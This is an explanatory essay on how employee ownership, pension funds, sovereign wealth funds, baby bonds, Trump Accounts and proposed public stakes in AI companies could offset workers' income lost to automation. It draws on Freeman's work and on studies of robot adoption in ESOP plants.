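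Even good evidence on layoffs in recessions may not apply to automation. A company that keeps its trained staff through a recession can use them again when customers return, but it has no such reason to keep them if a machine has taken over their tasks. The layoff figures come from ordinary business conditions, including recessions, so they cannot show what employee-owned firms would do if machines replaced labor on a large scale.

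### Losing a job and savings together

Workers who own shares in their employer can lose their jobs and savings at the same time. This happened to employees of the energy company Enron, who held retirement savings in its shares when it collapsed. Pilots and machinists at United Airlines accepted lower pay and benefits in exchange for a majority stake, which they lost when the airline went bankrupt.

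Freeman and his co-authors asked Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of diversification, how much company stock a worker could sensibly hold. Markowitz put the best amount at around 9% of a worker's total wealth and thought 10% or even 15% would not be imprudent. In 2013, five sixths of American families with stock in an employer were below the 15% limit. Freeman suggests the limit may be too strict for ESOP firms, which are less likely to fail or lay people off.

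Under the 15% limit, a stake large enough to make up for a serious fall in pay will usually be too large for an ordinary worker to hold safely in one company. The average account in the earlier ESOP example holds $100,000, and a worker with that account would need total wealth of about $667,000 to stay within the limit.

Freeman and his co-authors also reply that workers usually receive ESOP shares on top of normal pay. Blasi and colleagues cite a study of all ESOP adoptions from 1980 to 2001, in which other pay stayed constant or rose. Unlike the pilots at United, a worker who loses shares received this way is no poorer than if the company had never offered them. The worker may still have too little saved elsewhere. In one study, only 47% of ESOPs with under 100 employees and 57% of larger ones had a second, diversified retirement plan alongside them.

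Freeman and colleagues propose capping the employer shares that workers buy with their own retirement savings at 10% of the assets in their 401(k), the standard American workplace savings account. A worker with $50,000 in the account could put at most $5,000 into the employer's shares. The cap would not count shares that the company contributes as a match, so a worker could still end up with far more than 10% of the account in employer shares.

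Company shares can protect workers when their own employer automates, but they add to workers' losses if automation by competitors takes the employer's business. If a translation agency replaces its translators with software and its profits rise, gains on the shares they keep can offset their lost wages. But if customers start using the software directly, the agency may fail, and the translators would lose both their jobs and the value of their shares.

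### How employee-owned firms automate

Research on automation in employee-owned firms is new. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2024) reported in *Are Employee-Owned Firms Luddites?* that they knew of no earlier evidence. The most detailed results come from Adrianto and Ben-Ner, who studied job advertisements from American manufacturing plants between 2010 and 2022 in *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*. They counted a plant as using robots or AI once its advertisements for production jobs mentioned skills in that technology.

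The table shows how many plants used each technology in 2022. The last two columns give the odds that a plant in an ESOP company used that technology divided by the odds for a conventional plant, so 1 would mean no difference.

| | Conventional plants | ESOP plants | Odds ratio, allowing for size, industry and area | Odds ratio, with further controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0.46% | 1.96% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
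| AI | 0.54% | 2.35% | 2.6 | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

With further controls for whether the company is publicly traded and whether it already uses the other technology, the difference in robot use remains, but the difference in AI use could be due to chance. Robot use also rose by about 0.6 percentage points after companies introduced an ESOP, compared with similar plants.

The explanation in the abstract of the same work is that employee owners welcome automation because they share in the returns. It is doubtful, though, that they decide whether to automate. Freeman and colleagues cite a survey in which employees directed how the trustee voted their shares in board elections at only 14% of ESOP firms. Managers may instead meet less resistance to automation. Adrianto and colleagues found that unionized plants in conventional firms were less likely to adopt robots, while unions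 made no difference in employee-owned firms. Managers at two cooperatives in Mondragon, a large Spanish group of worker-owned businesses, told the researchers that nobody opposed automation because nobody would lose their job.

Workers with a stake in a company can gain when robots replace their colleagues, even if the company becomes less profitable. American Compass quotes an executive who says that some employee owners love robots because they "will work all night and they don't take any profit-sharing". Suppose that 100 workers divide $1 million of annual profits equally, so each receives $10,000. The company then replaces 20 of them with robots that together cost $100,000 a year more than those workers' wages. Profits fall to $900,000, but each of the remaining 80 workers now receives $11,250. An ESOP weakens this incentive because the company has to pay to buy out the 20 who leave.

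The evidence on how employee ownership affects jobs after automation is limited. Adrianto and Ben-Ner found that after adopting robots, ESOP plants increased their job advertisements by about 80 more than conventional plants did. But ESOP plants are much larger, and when Adrianto and colleagues adjusted for size, hiring grew more in conventional firms. Advertisements are also a poor measure of employment. In Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun's *Robots and Work* (2025), plants that adopted robots increased their advertisements by about 150% but their employment by only 15%. A plant that replaces assemblers with technicians will advertise more jobs even if its workforce shrinks.

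Adrianto and Ben-Ner had data on actual employment at only 36 ESOP plants that adopted robots and 40 that adopted AI. They compared these with ESOP plants that had not adopted the technology and found no clear change in jobs after plants adopted robots. For AI, they found a gain of 237 jobs per plant in one calculation, but the gain was not statistically significant when they measured it proportionally. They did not compare employment with that at conventionally owned plants that adopted the technology, or follow the workers whose tasks the machines took over. Their data end in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared.

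Even if employee-owned firms keep their workers, workers at other firms may lose their jobs instead. In *Robots and Work*, plants without robots lost employment as their competitors automated. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a related problem, in which firms automate more than is good for them as a group. A firm that automates saves the full wage but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the workers it dismisses spend less at every firm in the market. Profit sharing reduces the excess automation, because workers spend part of what they receive, but cannot eliminate it, because a deal between one firm and its own workers does not make up for the sales that other firms lose.

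In the same model, no firm would share profits voluntarily, because each firm keeps the most profit by sharing none. That would change if sharing raised productivity enough to cover its cost. Freeman expects such a gain, but the French study did not find one.

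## How to give people a stake beyond their own employer

In 2015 Freeman wrote in IZA World of Labor that employee ownership "potentially has the greatest economic benefit" of the ways to spread capital, and mentioned pension and mutual funds only in passing. But by 2018 he was arguing that if robots do even half of what machine-learning experts expect, employee ownership alone is unlikely to make up for the income that shifts to machines, and that workers would also need a stake in the economy as a whole.

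### The size of workers' stakes

Freeman used the 2014 General Social Survey to estimate how much employee ownership and profit sharing could add to workers' incomes. Among private-sector employees who owned stock in their company, the median holding was worth $10,000, and the median ratio of stock to salary was 23%. At that ratio, a 5% gain in the stock over a year is worth about 1% of salary. The median profit-sharing bonus was 5% of salary, and the median gain-sharing bonus was 4%. Freeman concluded that extending these plans more widely might add about 5% to median income, which would be welcome if wages were rising but too little if technology held them down.

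In the earlier example, a worker's pay falls by $20,000, from $50,000 to $30,000. A typical holding of $11,500 in company stock would bring in $575 a year, and a typical profit share $2,500. The profit share would also end with the old job.

Newer surveys support Freeman's conclusion. Klein, Blasi and colleagues (2023) report in *Report for the Second Quarter, July 2023* that the typical worker-owner held about $15,000 of company stock in 2022. A 5% gain on that would be worth $750. American share prices had roughly doubled since 2014, but the typical stake had grown by only half. Averages are much higher because a minority own a great deal. In Federal Reserve data for 2022, families with employee stock held $119,628 on average but only $5,000 at the median (Blasi and Kruse, 2024, *Federal Data/Datasets on Employee Share Ownership*).

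### Who is left out

These medians cover only people who already have a stake. In 2018, 47% of private-sector employees had some form of ownership or profit sharing, according to NJB Magazine. Rutgers University counts about 15.2 million ESOP participants, but according to American Compass, only about three million workers have significant stakes in private ESOP companies.

The share of employees who own company stock barely changed overall between 2002 and 2018, but it fell by about 13 percentage points among people earning $50,000–75,000 and rose among those earning more. Blasi, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *Report for the First Quarter, January-March 2023*, conclude that companies pushed the "working middle class" out of their plans. Klein and colleagues found that 27% of men and 9% of women owned company stock in 2022. The figure was 22% for both in 2014, and such a sharp change may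 partly reflect a small sample.

Even if every firm shared ownership, many people would gain little from automation. A warehouse worker who loses a job to a robot also loses any future grants of shares. Carers, students and people too ill to work have no employer. Public-school teachers work for governments, which have no shares to give. A hairdresser could own part of a salon, but salons use little automation, so the profits from it would go to the shareholders of other companies.

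American Compass recommends only expanding ESOPs, supported by a proposed federal investment facility. That would help more employees own shares in their own firms but do nothing for people outside those firms.

### Pension funds

In *The Unseen Revolution* (1976), the management writer Peter Drucker estimated that, through their pensions, employees of private firms owned about 25% of US equity, and public employees, non-profit staff and the self-employed owned another 10%. He expected workers to own at least half by 1985.

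According to Freeman, the pension funds' share instead leveled off slightly above 35%. Drucker had expected growth in traditional pensions, which promise a set income in retirement. Employers turned to individual accounts such as the 401(k), where the pension depends on contributions and investment returns. People with little money to spare save little in these accounts. Freeman and his co-authors wrote in their brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that half of American households owned no stock. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security, the state pension, into private investments, but the plan failed.

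Sweden did something similar in the 1990s. Workers there must put 2.5% of their pay into investment funds, which they can choose. This is part of a total contribution of 18.5%, most of which pays for current pensions, though Freeman describes it as a surcharge on top of the existing state pension. He cites evidence that the invested money earned about 4% more a year than it would have in the main system.

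Contributions of 2.5% on a $50,000 salary, or $1,250 a year, would grow to about $119,000 over 40 years at a 4% return after inflation. That is far more than the typical American worker holds in company stock, and the money is spread over many firms. But people can withdraw it only when they retire, as Freeman points out, so it would not help a 45-year-old whose wages have just fallen.

### Sovereign wealth funds

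A sovereign wealth fund, which invests public money in shares and other assets, can benefit people of any age. Texas created the first, the Permanent School Fund, in 1854 to support its schools from public land. In 2017 it held $41.4 billion and spent $1.06 billion on schools. Norway's fund, built on oil and gas, is the largest. It was worth $1.03 trillion in 2017, or $193,000 per Norwegian, and has since roughly doubled. Norwegians benefit from it through government spending rather than direct payments.

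Freeman's preferred example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, the only one that regularly pays residents directly. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and gives every resident, including children, the same yearly dividend. Payments have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008, though the 2008 figure included a one-off energy rebate of $1,200.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether Alaska's dividend made people work less. They compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before payments began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on overall employment, but it raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people cut their hours while others found work because Alaskans had more to spend.

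Freeman takes the results of a study of Alaska's dividend as evidence that it works well as an income transfer, but the study can't show what a payment large enough to live on would do. Alaska paid for the dividend with oil money, so the results also leave out any harm from the taxes another government might need to raise.

### Paying every American $2,000 a year

The United States has about 340 million residents. Paying each of them $2,000 a year would cost $680 billion. If the fund earned 4% after inflation and paid out only that return, it would need:

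$680 billion ÷ 0.04 = $17 trillion, or $50,000 per resident

At the end of 2025, all listed American companies were worth roughly $70 trillion, so the fund would have to own about a quarter of their stock. It would be more than twice as large as all the world's sovereign wealth funds combined were in 2018, when Freeman wrote. Yet $2,000 would replace only a tenth of the pay that the worker in the earlier example lost.

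Freeman recognized that such a fund would need money from something other than land and oil. He suggested that governments find ways to earn money from the scientific knowledge they pay for, since modern economies depend on it, but he did not explain how. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and companies can generally keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. Universities earn only a few billion dollars a year from licensing, so even if the government took all of it, the fund would grow very slowly. The government could instead demand shares in companies that use its research, but it would be hard to decide how much each firm owed for something like the internet.

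### Baby bonds and Trump Accounts

In their policy brief on inequality in general, Freeman, Blasi and Kruse also proposed "baby bonds" that would give every newborn citizen a small capital stake at age 21. They did not name an amount.

Congress created something close to this in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track US shares, and the child cannot normally withdraw it before the year they turn 18. At 5% annual growth after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years, which would provide about $96 a year at a 4% return.

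Families can add up to $5,000 a year. A child whose family adds the full amount every year will have about $143,000 at 18, nearly 60 times as much as a child who has only the government's money. The accounts give more children some capital but could also widen the gaps between them.

The government would have to deposit about $20,800 at birth for every child to have $50,000 at 18, the amount needed for a $2,000 yearly return. With 3.6 million births a year, that would cost about $75 billion annually. This is much cheaper than building a $17 trillion fund at once, but it would do nothing for people already working.

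Private donors are adding money to Trump Accounts. The investor Brad Gerstner expected more than $100 billion in commitments within a year (Bennett 2026, *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*), which would be about $1,400 for each American under 18. New Treasury rules also let wealthy people give shares in their own companies through a charity (Lake 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). In November 2026 Elon Musk pledged two SpaceX shares for every child, worth about $18 billion in total (Berkowitz 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). That is roughly $250 per child, all in one company. Gifts on this scale are unusual, and a government cannot count on donors to repeat them for children born later.

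### Public funds for AI shares

In February 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to plan a US sovereign wealth fund. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving the public a stake in them. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for a public stake in AI firms.

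OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned "universal capital accounts" as one way to support people if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. OpenAI also discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $125 per resident, and a 4% return would pay each resident $5 a year.

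Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes his bill, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Larger companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest so that the tax fell only on AI. Each year the government could spend 5% of the fund's average market value. Sanders expected the first dividends to be about $1,000 per person, with other money going to health care, education and housing.

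These promises are hard to reconcile. MoveOn's *Tell Congress*, a petition for the bill, puts the fund at nearly $7 trillion. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and dividends of $1,000 per person would use $340 billion of it. The bill also forbids the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Large American companies as a group pay out little more than 1% of their market value in dividends. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

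Sanders also wants the fund to use its votes to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. The president would appoint a seven-member board to oversee the fund, subject to Senate confirmation. This arrangement comes close to the government ownership of business that Freeman called "very dangerous". Several competing funds with non-voting shares would fit his views better.

Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with a large stake has a reason to keep AI companies from ever failing. The bill would ban the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could still rescue them with other money or regulate them lightly to protect the dividend. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may welcome public shareholders as protection against regulation and Chinese competition.

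Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. One important difference is that oil-rich governments turn income from a single industry into a broad set of investments, while a fund that can't sell its AI shares would stay tied to one industry.

A fund that owns mainly AI companies has an advantage if those companies earn more as they replace more workers, because its dividends would rise when people most needed them. But competition could pass the gains on to customers and to firms that use AI, as with the machine in Freeman's thought experiment. In that case, a fund that owned shares across the economy would capture more of the gains.

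A survey found 69% support for making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). But Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

### Redistribution under another name

A tax-financed fund that pays everyone a dividend looks much like the redistribution Freeman rejected in 2015. If the government owns half of a company's shares, it receives half of the dividends, just as it would from a 50% tax on them. Alaska's dividend is a small basic income. Freeman's political objection to transfers also applies to such a fund.

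The main economic difference between an investment fund and immediate cash payments is that the fund saves the money first. Suppose the government raises an extra $300 billion a year, about 1% of national output. If it pays out the money immediately, each resident receives about $880 a year for as long as the tax continues. If it invests the money at 4% and reinvests the returns, the fund reaches $17 trillion after about 30 years. The fund can then pay each resident $2,000 a year without further tax, but until then it pays nothing to people who lose work.

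A one-time tax paid in shares, like the one Sanders proposes, avoids the wait by taking existing wealth. In principle it discourages new investment less than a yearly tax, because it applies only to companies that already exist. But investors who have lost half their shares once may expect it to happen again.

Freeman's case for ownership would be stronger if governments found dividends harder to cut than benefits, but Alaska's experience is not encouraging. In 2016 the governor vetoed half of the money for the dividend to reduce a budget deficit, and in 2025 each resident received only $1,000. Accounts in people's own names, like Sweden's, may be safer because a cut would take money that visibly belongs to someone. But a government can still take these over, as Hungary did with most private pension savings in 2010 and 2011.
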